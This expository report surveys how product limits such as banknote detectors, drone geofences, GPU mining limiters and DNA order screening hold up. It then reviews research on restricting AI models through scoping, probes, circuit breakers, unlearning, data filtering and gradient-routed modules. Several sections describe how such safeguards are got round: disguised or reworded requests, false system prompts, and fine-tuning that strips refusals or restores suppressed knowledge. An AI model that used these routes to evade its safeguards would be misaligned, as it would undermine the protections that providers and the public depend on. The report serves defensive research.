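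Nvidia did not restrict the cards it had already sold. It later extended the mining limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia labeled these cards "Lite Hash Rate," so buyers could tell they were limited. The limit disadvantaged people who wanted to mine, including gamers who might have mined when they weren't playing.

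Miners had a strong incentive to remove the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* reports that an unrestricted RTX 3070 made 62 million guesses per second and used 117 watts. The fastest CMP card made 86 million but used 320 watts, so the gaming card did about twice as much mining for the same electricity. At half speed and the same power, the RTX 3070 would have lost this advantage. A miner with hundreds of cards could double the income from each one by getting around the limit.

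Soon after the RTX 3060 went on sale, reports appeared that miners had bypassed its limiter. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* cites claims of 45 to 50 million guesses per second, but adds that at least one result seemed to involve an algorithm for a different currency, which the limiter was not designed to detect. If so, the miners had not necessarily broken the limiter, but it was too narrow, because it detected only one way of mining when the forbidden use was mining in general. The limit lost most of its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped relying on mining.

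### DNA suppliers that check orders and customers

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that researchers send them. Laboratories use this DNA for many kinds of research, but somebody could also order parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced measures against this in 2009, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued recommendations in 2010. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), both covered the sequence and the customer's legitimacy.

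The company first compares the order with databases of known genes. Under a US framework from 2024, an order raises concern if its best match is a sequence from a pathogen or toxin on a government list, according to the Center for Health Security. Looking for the best match should reduce false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones. If an order raises concern, the company examines the customer. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that the 2010 guidance already called for information about users and what they intended to do.

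This second check makes DNA screening more flexible than a banknote detector. A vaccine laboratory can still order a gene from a listed virus if it shows a legitimate reason. But customers have to provide information and may have to wait, and companies have to pay for staff, databases and secure records.

The list does not cover everything dangerous. HHS revised its guidance in 2023, partly because sequences that come from no listed organism might still cause harm in a new genetic setting (Federal Register, 2023). The older guidance also covered only double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs (the paired units that make up DNA), although modern techniques can convert one type of genetic material into another. The 2024 framework scheduled a broader definition of sequences of concern for October 13, 2026. But an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework,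 and as of September 2026 the government's page, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, still listed the new version as forthcoming.

The seller applies the limit, so customers cannot alter it, but they may be able to find a seller that does not screen. The 2024 framework tried to discourage this by requiring laboratories with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that complied with its screening rules. Suppliers only had to attest to their own compliance, however. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that self-attestation allowed dangerous gaps, and calls for audits and tests in which people try to get suspicious orders past the screeners. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* adds that suppliers should keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat even if each order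 looked harmless on its own. A Senate bill summarized by Congress Docket would require suppliers to screen all orders and check their customers.

Some laboratories can now make DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it from a seller. The guidance asks manufacturers to build screening into these machines, with regular updates to the database. The limit would then be part of equipment the customer owns, as it is in a copier.

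Screening has continued since 2009, and many of the largest suppliers do it voluntarily, which is good evidence that companies can afford it. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that screening would catch a determined attacker, because attempts are presumably rare and a company that misses one may never find out. The tests that ARI proposes would provide better evidence.

### When product limits last

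The table compares the cases with the three conditions in the hypothesis.

| Product | Signature of the forbidden use | Suppliers | Gain from removing or avoiding the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers and image software | Marks that central banks add to banknotes | Few copier makers at first, later many makers of printers and software | None for most owners | Still in use, with a contract to 2029 |
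| Drones | Location, which lawful flights can share | One dominant company | Access to restricted areas, useful to a minority | DJI replaced the barrier with warnings |
| Graphics cards | One mining algorithm | Very few | About twice the mining income | Reports of circumvention came quickly |
| Synthetic DNA | Resemblance to listed pathogens and toxins | Several large firms, many others, and benchtop machines | None for most buyers | Still in use, with disputed compliance |

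The graphics cards fit the hypothesis well. Nvidia had little competition and could recognize Ethereum mining, but every miner had a financial reason to defeat the limit. Copiers fit it reasonably well. A few companies dominated the market when the first detectors appeared. Washington Technology's *Color Printers and Copiers Begin to Morph* (1996) reports that Canon had 63 percent of US sales of full-color copiers and Xerox about 18 percent. Most copier owners never want to copy a banknote, so they have no reason to tamper with the detector.

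But banknote detection survived after printers and image software became much more common. The central banks dealt with the larger number of suppliers by developing one system and giving it to all of them. DNA screening has also lasted with many suppliers, although the weakest ones remain a problem. Having few firms therefore seems less important than having most firms adopt the same limit. A single dominant firm can bring this about, but so can a free common standard or a condition on funding.

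Drones are the clearest counterexample. DJI dominated the market, its drones could recognize restricted areas precisely, and most pilots had no need to fly over an airport. Under the hypothesis, DJI's limit on flights in those areas should have lasted, but the company dropped it. The hypothesis seems to need a condition about who wants the limit to continue. Central banks bear part of the damage from counterfeiting and pay to maintain the detection system. DJI got complaints from customers whose lawful flights it blocked, while most of the benefit went to airports and people on the ground. A limit that depends on a manufacturer's goodwill can disappear even if it works well.

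Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and a different selection might have suggested other conditions. The cases also show only what makes a limit last, not how well it prevents misuse. Banknote detectors have been in use for more than 20 years, but nobody can say how much counterfeiting they have prevented.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most obvious difference is that central banks can print a mark on every banknote, while an intruder's request to an AI model can read exactly like a maintainer's. Some requests are easier to recognize, such as one for the genetic sequence of a listed virus, and these resemble DNA orders. But people can word the same request in countless ways, while a DNA order must specify the molecule the customer wants. A classifier that screens AI requests must therefore recognize a request's meaning even in wording it has never seen, and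 it will make more mistakes than a copier detecting the circles on a banknote.

Whether the other lessons carry over depends on where the model runs. The provider of a hosted model is much more like a DNA supplier than a copier maker. It sees each request, can ask who the customer is, and can change the limit for everyone on the same day. Nvidia, by contrast, first limited only new cards, not those already in customers' computers. Like a DNA supplier, the provider can also ask for more information about a suspicious request before refusing it.

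Limits on AI models also share the weaknesses of DNA screening. Customers can go to a supplier with lower standards, and outsiders can't easily check whether a supplier screens as well as it says. DJI's decision is also relevant, because a provider that can tighten a limit overnight can withdraw it just as fast. A provider that loses customers to more permissive competitors will be under pressure to do so, unless a law or common standard holds those competitors to the same limit.

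An open-weight model is closer to a product that the customer takes home, but altered versions spread far more easily. Someone who disables the detector in a copier has altered only that copier. A workaround for a graphics card's restrictions can spread over the internet, but each miner still has to buy the cards. An altered open-weight model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Users still need a computer powerful enough to run it, which is a real obstacle for the largest models but hardly one for small models.

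The 1993 committee's argument for limits built into copiers is weaker for AI models. The office worker in that argument would have had to get around the copier's limits alone, and most people would have given up. But if one skilled person removes the refusals from a model and publishes the result, people without that skill can download it.

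## Experiments on making a model answer only one kind of request

Scoping makes a model refuse everything except one kind of request, the reverse of a copier that refuses only to copy banknotes. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues describe a business that could have used scoping. People got the customer chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, to write Python programs at the dealership's expense.

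Scoping could also prevent misuse that nobody thought to list. A car dealer's chatbot that answers only questions about cars will refuse questions about viruses, even if the dealer never considered them. But the developer can train the model on only some of the requests it should refuse, and the model may not refuse kinds it has never seen.

### Turning scope into a measurement

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested how well several methods restrict a model to permitted tasks. They sorted requests into three groups: accept requests, which belong to the permitted tasks; reject requests of kinds that appear in training; and reject requests of unseen kinds. For example, a model might be permitted only to judge whether a movie review is positive. It might be trained to refuse requests to summarize news articles, then tested with a request for a sandwich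 recipe. A perfectly scoped model would refuse all reject requests and no accept requests, and would still do the permitted task well.

Most of the requests came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. The researchers used eight of its categories, including sentiment analysis, summarization, question answering and program execution (working out the result of a described function). They added math word problems and Alpaca, a set of general requests. By default, they trained on 2,048 accept prompts and 2,048 reject prompts, divided evenly among the categories in each group, and tested on 256 new prompts per category.

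The main comparison used Mistral, Granite and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. It tested each method on the same requests, so the results are still useful for comparing the methods. Otherwise, they are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and small.

### How the methods work

The simplest method was a *system prompt* with instructions to answer only one kind of request, such as those related to sentiment analysis, and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The other methods kept this prompt and added something to it.

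*Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate the dataset's correct answers for requests it should accept and the same refusal for every request it should reject.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The better answer was the real answer for accept requests and the refusal for reject requests. The method also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behavior.

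A *probe* leaves the model unchanged. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the words of the request and fed the averages to the probe, a small neural network that accepted or rejected the request.

*Circuit breakers*, a method that other researchers had developed for dangerous requests, change the activations themselves. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

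Loss = α(t) × ‖h(a) − h′(a)‖² + β(t) × max(0, cos(h(r), h′(r)))

Here *a* is an accept request and *r* is a reject request. The original model's activations at certain layers are *h*, and those of the model in training are *h′*. The first part measures how far the activations for accept requests have moved, so minimizing it preserves the model's normal behavior on those requests. The second part depends on the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations for reject requests. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, at which point this part can't decrease any further. The weights α(t) and β(t) shift the emphasis between the two parts during training.

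Pushing activations at right angles to their original direction disrupts the model's ability to respond, so it often repeats a single token (a word or piece of a word) instead of politely refusing. Yunis and colleagues therefore counted such repetition as a rejection, along with answers that contained words like "cannot" or "sorry" in their first 30 characters.

### What the methods rejected

Two experiments on the Mistral model permitted several tasks at once. In the first, the model was supposed to accept six categories of classification and text generation and reject program execution and math problems. The second swapped the two groups. In both, the unseen kinds of request were question answering and the general Alpaca requests. The table gives average rejection rates, which should be low for permitted requests and high for unseen kinds.

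| Method | Classification and generation: permitted | Classification and generation: unseen kinds | Math and programming: permitted | Math and programming: unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
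| Probe | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

With every method except the system prompt, the model rejected at least 95 percent of requests of the kinds it had been trained to reject. Fine-tuning would therefore have looked successful if the test had included only those kinds.

Suppose the classification and generation model receives 100 permitted requests and 100 irrelevant ones of unseen kinds. At the average rates, the fine-tuned version answers 99 of the permitted requests and 72 of the irrelevant ones. The probe lets through 81 permitted requests and 9 irrelevant ones. With circuit breakers, the model answers 90 permitted requests and 21 irrelevant ones. With the system prompt alone, it also answers 90 permitted requests, but it answers 58 irrelevant ones.

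The probe makes the fewest mistakes in this example, 28, compared with 31 for circuit breakers and 73 for fine-tuning. But most users of a specialized assistant presumably ask about its specialty. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are permitted, the probe makes 180 mistakes, 171 of which are refusals of legitimate users, while fine-tuning makes 81 mistakes and DPO makes 55. A company that mostly wants to avoid annoying its customers might choose DPO, while one more worried about answering off-topic requests might still prefer the probe.

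The methods also differed in how well the model answered permitted requests. On a rough measure of answer quality from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model scored 0.46 on classification and generation, while the model with circuit breakers scored 0.25, the same as with the system prompt alone. Fine-tuning had trained the model on the permitted tasks, whereas circuit breakers are designed to leave its performance on them unchanged.

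The exact rates deserve little weight because they come from one model and only two unseen kinds of request, and they varied considerably between categories. Yunis and colleagues found circuit breakers hard to tune, because training for slightly more or less time could change the results a lot. They recommended starting with fine-tuning and probes unless the available examples of requests to reject were too similar to one another.

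### Why variety helps fine-tuning

In another experiment, Yunis and colleagues increased the number of categories among the reject examples while keeping the total at 2,048. Circuit breakers did relatively well when there were few categories, but fine-tuning worked much better as the number grew. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the improvement came from their variety.

A likely explanation is that a model can fit a narrow set of examples with a narrow rule. If every reject example asks for a summary, the model can fit them all by learning to refuse summaries, which does not teach it to refuse requests for recipes. If the examples also include dialogues, stories and unfinished sentences, refusing everything except the permitted task becomes a simpler way to fit them.

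In the table, fine-tuned models rejected 28 percent of unseen requests after training on two reject categories and 52 percent after training on six. The permitted tasks also differed between the two experiments, so the variety of reject categories may not account for the whole difference.

Variety in the reject examples also matters when the scope is very narrow. Yunis and colleagues tried to make a model summarize news and refuse other kinds of summary. Most methods could do this if the reject examples included other kinds of summary. When they didn't, circuit breakers and the probe did better than fine-tuning.

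### What changed inside the models

The researchers compared the Mistral model's activations for the same requests before and after training to see how the methods differ internally. Fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations only near the end of a request. Circuit breakers changed them throughout, at least for the kinds of reject request used in training. For kinds not used in training, the change was smaller but still larger than with the other two methods.

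Yunis and colleagues suggest that this explains why circuit breakers were harder to trick in their tests. The attacks included adding a false system prompt to the request, asking a permitted question first, and having another model rewrite the request repeatedly until one version worked. Fine-tuning alone did poorly against them. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe again blocked many permitted requests, and no method came close to stopping every attack. The explanation is plausible, since changes near the end of a request leave most of the original processing intact for an attacker to exploit. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of methods, which differ in other ways too.

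### System prompts on newer models

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *OffTopicEval* that poor results with system prompts in 2024 were due to both the method and the models. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialized assistants, such as one for banking and one for scheduling medical appointments, and tested them with 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a model disguise each question as one the assistant might normally handle, without changing the underlying question. The table shows the English results for some of the stronger models.

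| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

By 2025, a system prompt was enough to make the best models refuse nearly all plain off-topic questions, but many of them still answered disguised ones. The disguises followed a standard recipe, so even the high scores do not show that a model will resist a determined user. Lei and colleagues report that a further transformation got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer programming questions outside their assigned roles.

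Answering a disguised off-topic question can also make a model less likely to refuse a plain one afterward. Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, normally refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 percent immediately after it had answered a disguised one.

A small change to the prompt sometimes helped a lot. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question, telling the model to forget the preceding text and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85.4 percent of disguised questions and still answered 98.3 percent of permitted ones. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 (27B) answered only 37.1 percent of permitted questions, down from 73.7 percent. A company would need to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

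Models that process images as well as text can be much worse at following such instructions. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four older open models. In their biology test, models given a system prompt refused at most 3 percent of out-of-scope questions. They then tried steering, which adds a pattern associated with refusal to the model's activations as it runs. With one version of the method, the model refused 95 percent of out-of-scope questions but also 97 percent of permitted ones. After they trained the system to leave permitted questions alone, it wrongly refused only 0.5 percent of them and still refused 95 percent of out-of-scope questions.

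### Newer detectors

In a small follow-up to Yunis and colleagues' work, Delcourt and colleagues tried to restrict two Llama 3.2 models to questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A probe blocked almost all humanities questions put to the larger model, which cut its accuracy on them from 67 percent to less than 1 percent. Its accuracy on the permitted subjects also fell, from 51 to 44 percent, and the smaller model's fell from 38 to 20 percent. A system prompt and fine-tuning had little effect on off-topic answers in either model.

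A company may want to set the rate of wrongful refusals in advance. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe on a single layer. It scores a sample of permitted requests that the probe has not seen and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share would be rejected. With a target of 5 percent and a sample of 999 requests, the probability of rejecting a new permitted request is at most 5.1 percent (5 percent plus 1/1,000). This guarantee holds only if future permitted requests resemble the sample.

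The guarantee doesn't cover how many irrelevant requests the probe will catch. When the permitted requests were movie reviews and the irrelevant ones came from a translation dataset, it caught all of them. When the permitted requests concerned travel and the others concerned banking, it caught 94 percent. But when both groups were banking requests with different purposes, it caught only 4 percent in one analysis. The 4 percent is not a fixed limit, since the probe distinguished banking requests much better in a separate test on Llama 2. Similar requests were still the hardest to tell apart in both.

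Li and colleagues also reworded permitted banking requests without changing their purpose. The probe rejected 13 percent of these, while a detector of unusual activations rejected all of them. Besides helping attackers, rewording can therefore cause wrongful refusals if a detector treats unfamiliar wording as a sign of a forbidden subject.

All of these probes need examples of requests to reject. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, train a detector on permitted text alone. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a layer's activations into a small number of active features, many of which people can label. A feature might correspond to company acquisitions, for example. The detector works as follows:

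1. It finds the 10 most active features at each layer, ignoring those that are common in all kinds of text.
2. From permitted examples, it learns how often each feature in one layer appears together with each feature in the next.
3. It gives new text a high score if its features form combinations that are rare in the permitted examples.
4. It rejects text whose score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested the new detector on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with an existing method that checks how much more probable a text becomes after the model is fine-tuned on permitted material. The existing method was better when the permitted and rejected subjects were very different. With newsgroup posts as the permitted text, the new detector on the smaller model had to reject 62 percent of the posts to catch 95 percent of movie reviews, while the existing method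 had to reject less than 1 percent.

The new detector did better on news articles, where only one section was permitted. To catch 95 percent of the other articles, it had to reject between 3 and 51 percent of permitted ones, depending on the section, compared with 67 to 80 percent for the older method. It did poorly on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 narrow types of request, where the smaller model had to reject 83 percent of permitted requests and the larger one 48 percent. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse, so that many different requests activate the same ones.

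Some of the detector's mistakes were understandable. When only business news was permitted, it let through a technology article about a computer company's quarterly loss, which could have belonged in either section. The labeled features can show an operator why the detector let an article like this through, although the labels are sometimes odd. The labels for an article about Microsoft's messaging software included electron interactions and superconductivity.

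### A guarantee against rewording

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how likely their system is to produce a given off-topic answer. The limit holds for every possible prompt, whereas experiments can test only the attacks that researchers think of. The system pairs a general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The general model proposes an answer, and the system discards it if it is much more probable under the general model than under the guide, because such an answer is probably off topic. After a set number of failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

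The guide never sees the user's request, so rewording the request cannot change the guide's verdict on a given answer. For an answer *y* to any prompt *x*, the proof shows that

M(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × G(*y*)

where M is the probability that the whole system gives the answer, G is its probability under the guide, *N* is its length, *T* is the number of attempts and *k* sets how strict the comparison is. A smaller *k* makes off-topic answers less likely but also blocks more good ones.

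Emde and colleagues measured how the restriction affected scores on a set of medical questions. Without it, the general model scored 73.4 percent. When they limited the probability of each off-topic answer in their test set to 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7 percent. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, it was 47.7 percent.

The limit applies to each answer separately, and there are so many possible off-topic answers that the chance of getting any one of them can be much higher than the limit for a single answer. Another weakness is that the guide does not take the request into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that would be a good answer to a question about tax returns.

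A working product can combine simpler measures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit molecular structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A filter rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam before the system searches its documents. The system prompt then tells the model to say when the documents do not contain an answer and direct the user to the support team. Occasional irrelevant answers are tolerable in such a help desk, so it has little need for a mathematical guarantee.

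### Off-topic is different from harmful

The experiments mostly test whether a model can recognize a change of subject, such as from movie reviews to recipes. Recognizing harm is harder because a harmful request can be on the permitted subject. For example, a programming assistant limited to code review would answer an intruder's request if it were identical to a maintainer's. The weak results on similar banking requests suggest that detectors have trouble well before the requests become identical.

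Scoping is therefore most useful when the harmful use lies outside the product's subject. A medical scheduling assistant does not need to look for security flaws, so refusing to do so has almost no effect on its legitimate users. For a security assistant, scoping can block irrelevant requests but does not help decide which security requests to answer. An agent's scope must also cover its actions, which none of these experiments measured.

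A refusal also leaves the capability in place. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* argues that AI systems in high-stakes settings should know what they need for their intended application "and nothing more." That would require removing other capabilities or never teaching them. Rejection rates don't measure whether a developer has done this, because a model that can write a recipe but refuses scores the same as one that never learned how.

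## Experiments on removing or separating capabilities during training

Unlearning, data filtering and confining a subject to a removable part of the network all aim to limit what a model knows rather than its willingness to answer. These methods differ most in how easily someone with a copy of the model can restore the knowledge.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model fine-tuned to refuse questions about viruses still has the facts it learned from thousands of documents in its weights, because a short round of fine-tuning changes only how it responds. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker who fine-tunes a copy does not have to teach it virology, because a few examples of answered questions can be enough to remove the wrapper.

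If the model never learned the facts, an attacker can't recover them just by removing a safeguard. The attacker has to find text that contains the facts and train the model on enough of it, which takes more data, computing power and expertise. This is still much easier than training a model from scratch, since the model has already learned English and general biology.

Fine-tuning can also accidentally undo safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Models whose knowledge of these threats had been suppressed after training quickly recovered it, while models that had never learned it did not acquire it.

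### Unlearning

The suppression in that test used circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations and were also used in the scoping experiments. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) similarly pushes the activations for unwanted text toward a random pattern, while keeping those for other text unchanged. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in unwanted text.

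Unlearning can appear very successful even when fine-tuning can quickly restore what the model lost. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared RMU, an unlearning method, with data filtering as ways to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. RMU made the models much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical articles, the RMU model returned to normal performance with one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained with the most effective filter. The RMU model improved sharply almost at once, which suggests that it still had most of the knowledge.

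It would be better to find and delete the part of the network that holds the unwanted knowledge, but *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this is difficult after training. Models could relearn a pruned concept very quickly, perhaps because researchers had not found all the parts of the network that held it.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

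O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter discarded every document with two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen." This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried having a classifier review the flagged documents, which cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5 percent. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

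The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46 percent on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the first test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breakers reduced scores slightly more. Knowledge of unrelated subjects did not decline.

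*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, with a smaller effect. The researchers used a classifier to find and remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. But the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment is better evidence about the filter's side effects than about how well it protects against misuse. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

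Their experience also shows that choosing a filter is hard. A large model with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly *increased* the trained model's accuracy on weapons questions. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

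Filters that keep or discard whole documents also waste useful text. One document in Rathi and Radford's data describes a hydroponic farm and mentions in passing that fresh vegetables can carry *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must either discard the farming information or let the model learn a little medicine. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, so that the model could learn from the rest of the document. In the strongest version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

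The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, but no worse on other subjects. In open-ended answers, filtered models used medical words without understanding them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford ran these tests after instruction or chat training, so the knowledge gap persisted through at least a simple version of the training that turns a model into a product.

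Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. After the same refusal training, the model with the strongest token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused general requests. Rathi and Radford think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model did not learn to separate medical requests from general ones well and refused both at similar rates.

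Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing harmful behavior. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

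### Steering a subject into one part of the model

Filtering has two drawbacks for a developer with many kinds of customer. The model still learns the unwanted subject from any documents the filter misses, and the developer must train a second model to serve customers who legitimately need the subject.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, addresses both. In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on the current text, and any weight can change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, whose values are usually 1 or 0 and depend on the subject of the text. For example, the mask might let text about viruses change only a reserved group of weights. The whole network still helps predict the text, but only the reserved weights learn from it. Deleting them after training should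 remove most of what the model learned about viruses.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and chose trees, forests and woodlands as the subject to remove. They added neurons to the model, steered learning from selected words in stories that mentioned any of these into the new neurons, deleted those neurons, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labeled only some of the unwanted stories, this method removed the subject better than filtering, which left the unlabeled ones in the training data.

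Surprisingly, routing helps even with text nobody labeled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. In another experiment, they routed learning from the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. After training, the words most similar to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, related text apparently uses and changes that part too.

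*Selective gradient masking*, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, presented in December 2025, is a stricter version. The original method masked gradients as they passed through the network, which disturbed the learning of other weights and let some information reach weights outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues calculate the full gradient first and then set it to zero for every weight that should not change. They treat three groups of text differently:

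- Text labeled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labeled as wanted passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled text uses and changes all the weights.

The researchers measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the model by training models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

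A second test used more realistic labels, which came from Wikipedia's own imperfect classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, whether the filter discarded only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. However, masking needed 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

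### GRAM: a shared core with modules

A provider might want to offer virology capabilities to some customers and cybersecurity capabilities to others. If it did this by filtering the training data, it would have to train a separate model for each combination. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the combinations from one training run.

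A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's numbers separately. GRAM keeps a single shared attention part. It gives the feed-forward part a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. In the main experiment there were four modules, each a tenth as wide as the core. The feed-forward part adds up the outputs of whichever pieces are on:

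output = *m*₁ × E₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × E₂(*x*) + *m*₃ × E₃(*x*) + *m*₄ × E₄(*x*) + *m*₅ × E₅(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that enters this part, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its piece is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module, the output for a customer who may use virology and nothing else on the restricted list is E₁(*x*) + E₂(*x*).

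During training, the label on each batch of text determines which pieces run and which change. The table shows the rules for a virology batch, and batches on the other restricted subjects work the same way.

| Batch | Pieces that run | Pieces that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Every piece that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the shared parameters in half of batches |
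| Unlabeled text | The core and all modules | Everything |

Running a random module with some general batches trains the core to work whether or not a module is on. The rule for virology batches is a compromise that lets the shared parameters learn from some of the restricted text. In tests on stories, Roland and colleagues found that more of this learning improved the model's general performance and its knowledge of permitted subjects, but also left more restricted knowledge in the model after they switched a module off.

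To serve the model, the provider sets *m* to 0 for each module the customer should not have. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 capability profiles. Filtering would require a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues report results for the core alone, with each single module, and with all four modules, but not for the ten profiles with two or three modules. Still, the model kept its performance on permitted subjects with all four modules on, a combination that never occurred in training. A provider could choose the profile according to what it has verified about the customer.

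### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each capability by the model's loss on text about that subject. Loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because progress slows as training goes on, and a tiny improvement near the end can take as much computing power as a large one near the beginning. They therefore convert loss into an amount of training. The comparison is with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that learned from all the data:

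compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's own final loss)

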